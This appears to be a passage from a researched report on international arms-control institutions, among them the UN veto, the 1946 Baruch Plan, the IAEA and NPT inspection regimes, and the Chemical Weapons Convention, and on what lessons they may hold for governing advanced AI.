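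Inspectors are also vulnerable to vetoes. In September, Russia and China blocked a one-year extension for the UN experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, although eleven of the fifteen Security Council members supported it (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions stayed in force because European governments had restored them in 2025 through a mechanism that a veto could not stop. An AI inspectorate would run the same risk if it needed a body with vetoes to renew its mandate.

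### Attempts to soften it

Article 108 lets any veto holder block an amendment to remove the veto, so reformers have looked for ways around it. The first important one was the Uniting for Peace resolution, adopted in November 1950 after the Soviet delegate had returned to the Council. It allows the General Assembly to take up a crisis when the Council is deadlocked and recommend collective action, including force. The Council can refer the matter to the Assembly by a procedural vote, which no member can veto. It did so in February 2022, and within days the Assembly had deplored Russia's aggression against Ukraine. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, so it cannot impose sanctions that members must apply.

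Other reformers have asked the five to limit their use of the veto voluntarily. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that permanent members give it up in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have backed the idea. A similar code of conduct, which also covers elected members of the Council, has 130 supporters. France and Britain are the only permanent members that support the code, and they give up little by doing so because neither has cast a veto since 1989. The three permanent members that still use the veto have made no such commitment.

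In April 2022 Liechtenstein led a more formal attempt, and the Assembly agreed by consensus to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, unless it was already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the rule two months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had made vetoes especially embarrassing for Moscow. By the end of 2025 the Assembly had debated vetoes under the rule thirteen times. States do not have to explain their vetoes, but Security Council Report found that every state that had cast one had chosen to speak.

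There is little sign that having to face the Assembly deters states from using the veto. The number of vetoed drafts reached seven in 2024, the most since 1986. There might have been more without the rule, given the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, but nobody can show that. On 1 October 2026 the Assembly met to discuss the veto on the Iran experts. China defended its vote, and the European Union's delegate said no state should prevent the Council from functioning. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said such debates "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Russia vetoed the Western Sahara resolution four weeks later.

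## Why did the 1946 plan to control atomic energy fail?

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and put the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international authority, if every other country accepted the same controls. The talks failed mainly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its advantage first, and because Stalin had probably already decided to build a bomb whatever the terms.

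The negotiations took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 in its first resolution. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. The commission could only make recommendations to the Council, where the five great powers each had a veto.

### Why not just send inspectors?

Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee recruited five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the consultants unanimously concluded that banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors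 to check would not work (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

Much of the process that makes fuel for a power station also makes material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose inside a legal factory. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant of one type would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would also need to know where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They doubted that able people would want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its staff could not search for a kind of factory they had never heard of.

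They worried even more about national rivalry. As long as governments ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run the mines, refineries and plants that could lead to a bomb. Governments and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because a government running its own enrichment plant would be in breach whatever the plant was for. The scheme depended on uranium being necessary for any bomb or reactor. The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff knew what to look for. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no single state would have them all if the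 system collapsed and each government seized whatever was on its soil.

The consultants wrongly assumed that nuclear fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with another form of the same element so that it would still run a reactor but would be very hard to use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode might teach about AI, notes that other scientists criticised the idea almost at once and that it has never worked well enough.

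The consultants also left open the hardest political question, which was when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee wrote in a covering letter that this would have to happen at some stage, but that the plan did not fix when. The committee was already worried about what the talks would reveal, and estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme.

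### What did Baruch change?

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, Baruch stated in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards, and the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee then promised to confirm him without a hearing. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan before presenting it on 14 June.

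Baruch's main addition to the earlier plan was punishment for violations. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the earlier plan as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties. Baruch wanted the treaty to list crimes, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and to fix the penalties in advance. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission, in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He argued there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

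Baruch also made the order of events more explicit. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile and hand over its know-how only once a control system was in "effective operation". But one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Baruch also left more room for private companies, particularly in mining and refining.

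Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, another would then work out how to make sure states obeyed the ban, and the veto would stay.

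| | Acheson–Lilienthal (March) | Baruch (14 June) | Gromyko (19 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants? | The Authority, which also runs the mines | The Authority, with varying control over mines | National governments |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At a later stage, with no date set | After controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
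| Who punishes a violator? | Left open, with early warning so that other states can act | Treaty members, with no veto | The violator's own courts, and the Security Council with its veto |

The role Gromyko wanted for the Council became clear only at the end of July, when he told a private meeting that the others had misread him as wanting only national punishment. He also said there that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. The historian Joseph Nogee, quoted by Wu, thought Gromyko's proposals "constituted no plan at all" because they were deliberately vague about control.

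### The vote of 30 December

In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The commission then turned to its scientists, who reported in the autumn that they knew of no facts that made effective control technically impossible. They declined to judge whether it was politically possible. The Soviet representative called their conclusions hypothetical because they relied mostly on information from the United States, which he considered incomplete.

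Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based largely on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but a newspaper report from that day, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), shows that it took place in the commission. The difference matters because the report still had to go to the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

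The Security Council sent the problem back to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in March 1947. The commission rejected twelve Soviet amendments and had declared an impasse by May 1948. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November.

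### Was it the veto?

Kihss called punishment without a veto "the only major item of divergence". This seems to understate the disagreement, because he also reported that Gromyko used the same meeting to ask again for a separate treaty banning the bomb and for item-by-item changes to the American text.

Several Americans thought the clause removing the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued in September 1946 that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and a Security Council veto would not stop them. The commission's report made a similar point, that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Wallace and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

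But if the clause changed so little, either Baruch could have dropped it or the Soviet Union could have accepted it without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch made it hard for himself to back down by telling the American public how much the clause mattered. The Soviet government had a better reason to care, since an attack in the name of the United Nations would probably have drawn in more countries than an American one. Even so, restoring the veto would not have settled the other disagreements.

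### Who gives up an advantage first?

The order of steps in Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium while the United States went on making bombs. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the United States wanted to see the Soviet Union's only two cards before deciding whether to play. Those cards were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet raw materials. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages having given up very little.

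Gromyko's proposed sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American forces had shrunk since the war and could not have defended Western Europe against a Soviet invasion, so officials in Washington regarded the bomb as a substitute for troops.

Exchanging small concessions in turn would have been difficult because each side's most valuable concession was information, which it could never take back if the other side left. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had destroyed, but it could not take back know-how it had given the Authority. Nor could the Soviet Union make the locations of its uranium secret again after revealing them to the Americans.

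In December 1945, American officials considered a State Department plan that would have allowed one stage to start before the previous one was complete. But when Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that month, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to restore them. Baruch's written promise to the Senate committee made it even harder for the United States to act first.

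### Was it inspection, or being outvoted?

Stalin opposed foreign missions working inside the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe see a trade-off that no drafting could have removed, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. A map of Soviet atomic plants would have shown American bombers where to strike. The United States also had reason to hide the size of its arsenal, which was still under twenty bombs in 1947.

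The commission's vote of ten to none for the American plan on 30 December gives some support to Soviet fears of a hostile majority. Under the adopted report, the same commission would have supervised the transition and decided when each stage was complete, so the Soviet Union would have relied on it to rule on when the United States had to disarm.

Soviet documents complicate this explanation. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was in New York that autumn. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned in October that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested proposing permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", and Stalin approved two days later. In December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make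 everyday decisions by majority vote.

By the end of 1946, then, the Soviet Union had accepted inspection in principle, at least on paper. But Molotov wanted the inspectors inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union could veto sanctions, and the negotiators never got as far as agreeing which Soviet sites the inspectors could enter. Holloway warns against reading the cables as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and offering a reasonable-looking alternative helped him do that.

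### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. This is a late recollection, but the timing of the programme supports it. Of the four explanations, this one has the best evidence. But Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so the Soviet decision may have depended partly on what Stalin expected from the Americans.

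Truman's government was not trying very hard either. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 it had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials also overestimated how well the United States would do without an agreement. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 percent of output. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Officials who believed Groves had much less reason to make a deal than those who believed Bush and Conant.

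### Could it have gone otherwise?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that an agreement, if reached, might soon have broken down. They describe the changes that could have made a difference as "distant counterfactuals". The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior place in the world, perhaps if Stalin had died in late 1945, or it might have had fewer conflicts with the United States in Europe and Asia. Leaders might have been far more frightened of an arms race. The two sides might have been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Or the United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force.

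Other writers put more weight on the American offer. Wu criticises the United States for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The historian Larry Gerber's *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982) is among the more sceptical works, which question whether the plan was a genuine attempt at cooperation. If the sceptics are right, the United States missed an opportunity to make a fairer offer, most obviously by changing the uranium survey and the open-ended wait for American disarmament. A fairer offer might have strengthened the case of Soviet advocates of inspection, but only Stalin could have accepted it, and there is little sign that he would have.

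### How much is AI like this?

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case because it seems to resemble that of advanced AI in some ways. Nuclear technology depended on rapidly advancing science, rival states competed over it, and many influential people thought it threatened human survival, while others hoped for enormous benefits.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list many differences between nuclear technology and AI, most of which make AI look harder to control. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies lead in AI and might keep developing it regardless of what governments agree. AI is already used across the economy, so an authority that took over all the dangerous work would be taking over a large existing business. Nuclear materials and tests are easier to detect than AI development. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but there may be no comparable AI disaster before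 governments have to decide on controls. The value of more nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of better AI does the same. If there is no such point, a state in the lead would have more reason to keep going.

Some of their contrasts are more encouraging. They thought that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and have less directly opposed interests. In 2021 they also described AI as much more open than the atomic project, but that judgement holds up poorly now that leading companies sometimes withhold new models even from government testers.

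Campaigners have drawn lessons from the plan's failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes it as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity, and recommends designing agreements to make that loss easier to accept. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly, and points to the weaker nuclear agency that governments created in 1957. If so, that would count against proposals for one joint international AI project.

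Both lessons rest on a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution against treating its outcome as the main evidence. Some of the 1946 consultants' reasons for rejecting partial measures also apply to AI at least as well as they did to uranium. Control is easier when dangerous work can be cleanly separated from useful work, and the consultants hoped denatured fuel would make that possible. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of uranium ore, which goes only into bombs and reactors. Inspectors would also again be trying to keep up with a science that developers understand better than they do.

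## What did states get for accepting nuclear inspections?

States that accepted nuclear inspections got help with civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament. Some also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which probably mattered more to them than the rest. The bargain took shape in two stages. The IAEA's statute, which negotiators finished in 1956, let inspectors check how countries used the agency's aid. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended inspection to all civilian nuclear material in the member countries that had renounced nuclear weapons.

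### Aid with inspectors attached

President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations in December 1953. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb too, and there was little prospect of an international authority owning the world's nuclear industry. Eisenhower's agency would work more like a bank, with the nuclear powers depositing uranium from their military stocks and the agency passing it on for peaceful uses. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, describe two aims in *Atoms for Peace*: raising living standards and reducing the material available for weapons.

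The bank was never used much. Many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly so they could choose who received American uranium, according to David Fischer's history of the agency's first forty years. The agency's own help came mostly as training, experts and equipment, worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s.

American officials knew that civilian nuclear aid could also bring a country closer to a bomb. John Hall, who ran the international division of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should drop the policy and concluded that it should not, because suppliers who worried less about weapons would take its place.

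The statute gave most of the power to a Board of Governors, which appoints inspectors, approves inspection agreements and decides whether a state has broken one. Bechhoefer and Stein say this was because a few states would supply nearly everything the agency had to offer, and they wrote the early drafts. The original text (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1958) reserved seats for the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Everyone understood these to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

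India devised the formula for the other reserved seats. It divided the world into eight regions and gave a seat to the most advanced state in each region that had none of the top five. This gave seats to India, Brazil, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Ten elected members and three rotating seats for uranium producers and aid suppliers brought the first Board to 23 members. It now has 35, including the ten most advanced states. Fischer found that by 1997 every state that had expected a continuous seat in 1956 had kept it except South Africa, which was off the Board from 1977 to 1995.

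A reserved seat on the Board carries no veto. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions, including whether a state has broken its agreement. But the Soviet Union secured a clause sending questions about violations on to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto. Baruch had tried to prevent such a veto in 1946. The Board's own penalties are mild. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board can cut off aid and ask for materials back. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority.

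Poorer states had little part in the drafting until 82 governments met in New York in September 1956. At that meeting they won a broad right for the General Conference to discuss the agency's work and make recommendations. Bechhoefer and Stein noted that this resembled what small states had gained for the UN General Assembly at San Francisco. The Conference must also approve the budget, but its only alternative is to send the draft back to the Board, which Fischer reports it had never done.

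### India's objections

India objected to how far inspections would reach. It wanted to put off the subject until the agency was running and then settle terms country by country. It also opposed any inspection of natural uranium, which it planned to use in the CIRUS reactor, and argued that such a rule would favour countries with their own uranium. France supported India on this point.

India also objected to inspectors following each new generation of material made from the original supply. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel another reactor and produce more material to inspect. If inspectors followed each new batch, a country that accepted help once might never be free of them. Another draft clause let the agency demand custody of plutonium that a country did not need for its reactors. The Indian delegate, Homi Bhabha, said this would let "23 gentlemen in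 Vienna" dominate the countries that took aid. Several developing countries compared the system to colonialism, and the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* records their fear of a world split into atomic "haves" and "have-nots".

The United States, Britain and Canada preserved most of the agency's inspection powers. Inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data", but India added words limiting the agency's rights to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". A state that built a plant without the agency's help therefore did not have to admit inspectors. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, which Canada had supplied in return for a promise of peaceful use but without agency inspections. India's complaint about unfairness had some merit, but India also benefited from avoiding inspections.

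Thailand, apparently with American encouragement, proposed another clause that let any state ask for inspection of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would ask to be inspected. A committee didn't bother to arrange how the agency would recover the cost. Twelve years later, the clause gave the agency a legal basis for inspecting nuclear activities in most of the world.

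### The treaty of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. The last deals with languages and copies, and the first ten provide as follows.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. |
| II | All other members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons. |
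| III | Those other members accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Every member may export nuclear material to them only under safeguards. |
| IV | All members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others must do so. |
| V | Nuclear-weapon states share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. |
| VI | All members negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. |
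| VII | Groups of states may create nuclear-free regions. |
| VIII | Amendments need a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state and every member on the IAEA Board. Members can review the treaty every five years. |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice. After 25 years, members decide whether to extend the treaty. |

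Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, including China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, and they are the same five that have vetoes on the Security Council. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and could do so only by giving up their weapons.

Article III reaches much further than the statute did, because it covers a state's peaceful plants whether or not anyone helped build them. It also requires a state to start negotiating its inspection agreement by the day it joins and to bring the agreement into force within eighteen months. Article VI has no deadline, inspectors or penalty. All five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT still have nuclear weapons, though the world total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to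 about 12,000. The cuts came mostly through deals between Washington and Moscow, and it is hard to tell how much Article VI contributed.

Article IV created a different problem by setting no limit on uranium enrichment. A member can legally build a plant that could make bomb material, as long as inspectors can watch it. It can then leave the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". It has to explain its decision to the other members and the Security Council, but the NPT gives neither a right to refuse.

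The treaty's 25-year term was a concession to countries such as Italy, which were reluctant to renounce the bomb for ever before they knew whether the nuclear powers would keep their promises. When the term ended in 1995, members made the treaty permanent without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and to support a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They finished the test ban on time, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. By making the treaty permanent, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage, the threat not to renew it. But a short extension would have left each of them unsure whether its neighbours would still be bound in ten years' time, and many had more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from slow disarmament.

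### Fairness and protection

West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries disliked a system in which inspectors would visit their nuclear plants but not those of their American and British competitors. Inspections took time, and an inspector might learn trade secrets. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, apart from those that mattered directly to national security. Britain followed within days, and France, the Soviet Union and China had made their own agreements by the end of the 1980s.

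These inspections are voluntary, and the agency visits only a few of the plants on offer because it has little money and more to learn elsewhere. They are unlikely to catch a violation, since the five nuclear-weapon states are allowed to have bombs and choose which sites to list. But the inspections did address part of the commercial complaint. If the United States and China offered to open only AI data centres of their choosing, that would be a similar gesture. It might make inspection easier for other countries to accept, but it would reveal little about the most advanced work.

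The NPT does not commit anyone to protect countries that give up nuclear weapons. In June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised, outside the treaty, to seek immediate Security Council action if anyone used nuclear weapons to attack or threaten such a country. If the attacker was a permanent member, it could veto that action. In 1995 all five nuclear powers pledged not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none, but only China made the pledge without exceptions.

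Alliances offered firmer protection. West Germany and Japan could both have built a bomb, but they joined the NPT in the 1970s while relying on an American commitment to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Ukraine got a much weaker commitment. It joined in 1994 and gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it is unclear whether keeping them would have deterred Russia, but other governments can see that the promise did not prevent an invasion.

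### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT at the start and accepted inspections. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

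Inspectors had been checking the material Iraq declared. The agency could in principle ask to see other sites, but in practice it had kept to the declared ones. One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium used large electromagnets, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. The American plan of 1946 had warned that an agency confined to inspection would struggle to find plants it was not expecting.

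In 1997 the Board approved a model for a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force. But the Board could not impose it on states that had already agreed to the older rules, so each may decline. Iran signed in 2003, never ratified, and stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

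### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring an inspection agreement into force until 1992, years past the deadline. Inspectors soon found that its account of how much plutonium it had made didn't match their samples. When the agency asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

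Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, which a US-led group of countries never finished. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

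The Board reported the matter to the Security Council, which did nothing of substance until 2006, when North Korea first tested a bomb. NPT members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The inspectors found the discrepancy within months, but the governments that received their findings could not agree on how to respond.

Much the same happened with Syria. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and the agency concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. The Board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed action, and the Council took none.

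### Iran and the limits of access

Inspections and penalties worked together best in Iran. After opponents of the government exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the agency investigated and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, credits those sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted nuclear limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent typical of weapons.

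On 12 June 2025 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined the war. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that were known to be operating, but Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to its highly enriched uranium, which inspectors should normally check every month. The agency's last figure was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for one bomb, so the missing stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further.

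When the Board met on 19 November 2026, inspectors had not seen it for a year and a half. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors have also never entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

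Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had already told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the state broadcaster.

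Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but not while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It has also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) takes these points from a confidential agency report. Grossi is right about the law, since nothing in the NPT suspends inspections because of a war. But Iran fears, as Stalin had reason to in 1946, that whoever learns where its plants are may bomb them, and this fear also gives it a convenient reason to hide uranium.

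The quarrel spread to the NPT's review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats said the United States had insisted on a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the conference to restore an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites. The conference decides by consensus, and its president, Do Hung Viet, chose not to put the text forward.

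The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over the proposed Middle East zone, and Russia had done so in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops occupied. Viet called the latest result "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, although he accepts that they can't ignore them. That would be hard when the regional issue is also the main dispute over compliance. The failure has no direct legal effect, because the NPT has been permanent since 1995 and members' duties do not depend on a new document.

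### An "IAEA for AI"?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is among those who have suggested the IAEA as a model for overseeing AI. In Wasil's version, an AI agency would support a ban on building the most advanced systems anywhere except in a joint international laboratory. States would accept such a ban only if they could check that nobody was breaking it, and the IAEA is one of the few international bodies with long experience of checking compliance. An AI agency might also pass on warnings in an emergency, as the IAEA does. Wasil doubts that the IAEA should be copied blindly, mainly because it relies on powerful states to act on what it finds.

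In his November 2024 essay, he wrote that the Iran deal "did not fully dissolve", but since then there have been two wars, and UN sanctions have returned. These events strengthen his argument that compliance rises and falls with politics. They weaken his suggestion that an agreement needs to hold only until a joint laboratory has made advanced AI safe, for which he mentions 10, 30 or 50 years. The Iran deal lasted less than three years before the United States left it.

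Uranium is also much easier to keep track of than software. At each plant, inspectors compare what should be there with what is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 505 kg. Then 15 kg is missing, and the agency would want an explanation, because it treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. The method has limits even for plutonium. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, which is one reason inspectors also use cameras and seals.

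The sum works because removing metal from a plant reduces the stock there. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the closing stock does not change. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that train models, but they could not learn from the count alone what the chips were computing. An AI agency would also have to keep revising its thresholds, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. The Additional Protocol shows how hard it is to tighten inspections once states have agreed to weaker ones.

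The nuclear bargain also exempted the countries furthest ahead. An AI treaty on the same pattern would subject countries without frontier developers to inspections and exempt the United States and China, where most of the dangerous work would be happening. Those two might well sign it, and other countries might too in return for chips, access to models and seats on a board. The treaty could keep the number of competitors small, which would make a later agreement between the leaders easier to reach, but it would not slow the race between them.

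## Can inspections bind powerful states without a veto?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, exempts none of its 193 members, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempted the five states that already had nuclear weapons. All members, including the United States, Russia and China, must destroy their chemical weapons and declare certain industrial plants. They must also admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, and no single member can veto an inspection.

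The treaty has worked well for weapons that states admitted having, but much less well when one state suspected another of cheating. Negotiators tried to add similar inspections to the ban on biological weapons, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines both treaties and three other arrangements to draw lessons for AI.

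### Seats for the largest chemical industries

A 41-member Executive Council supervises the OPCW between the yearly meetings of all members. At those meetings, the members elect the council for two-year terms, using a regional formula in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*.

| Region | Seats | Of which for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
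| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America, in turn | 1 | 0 |

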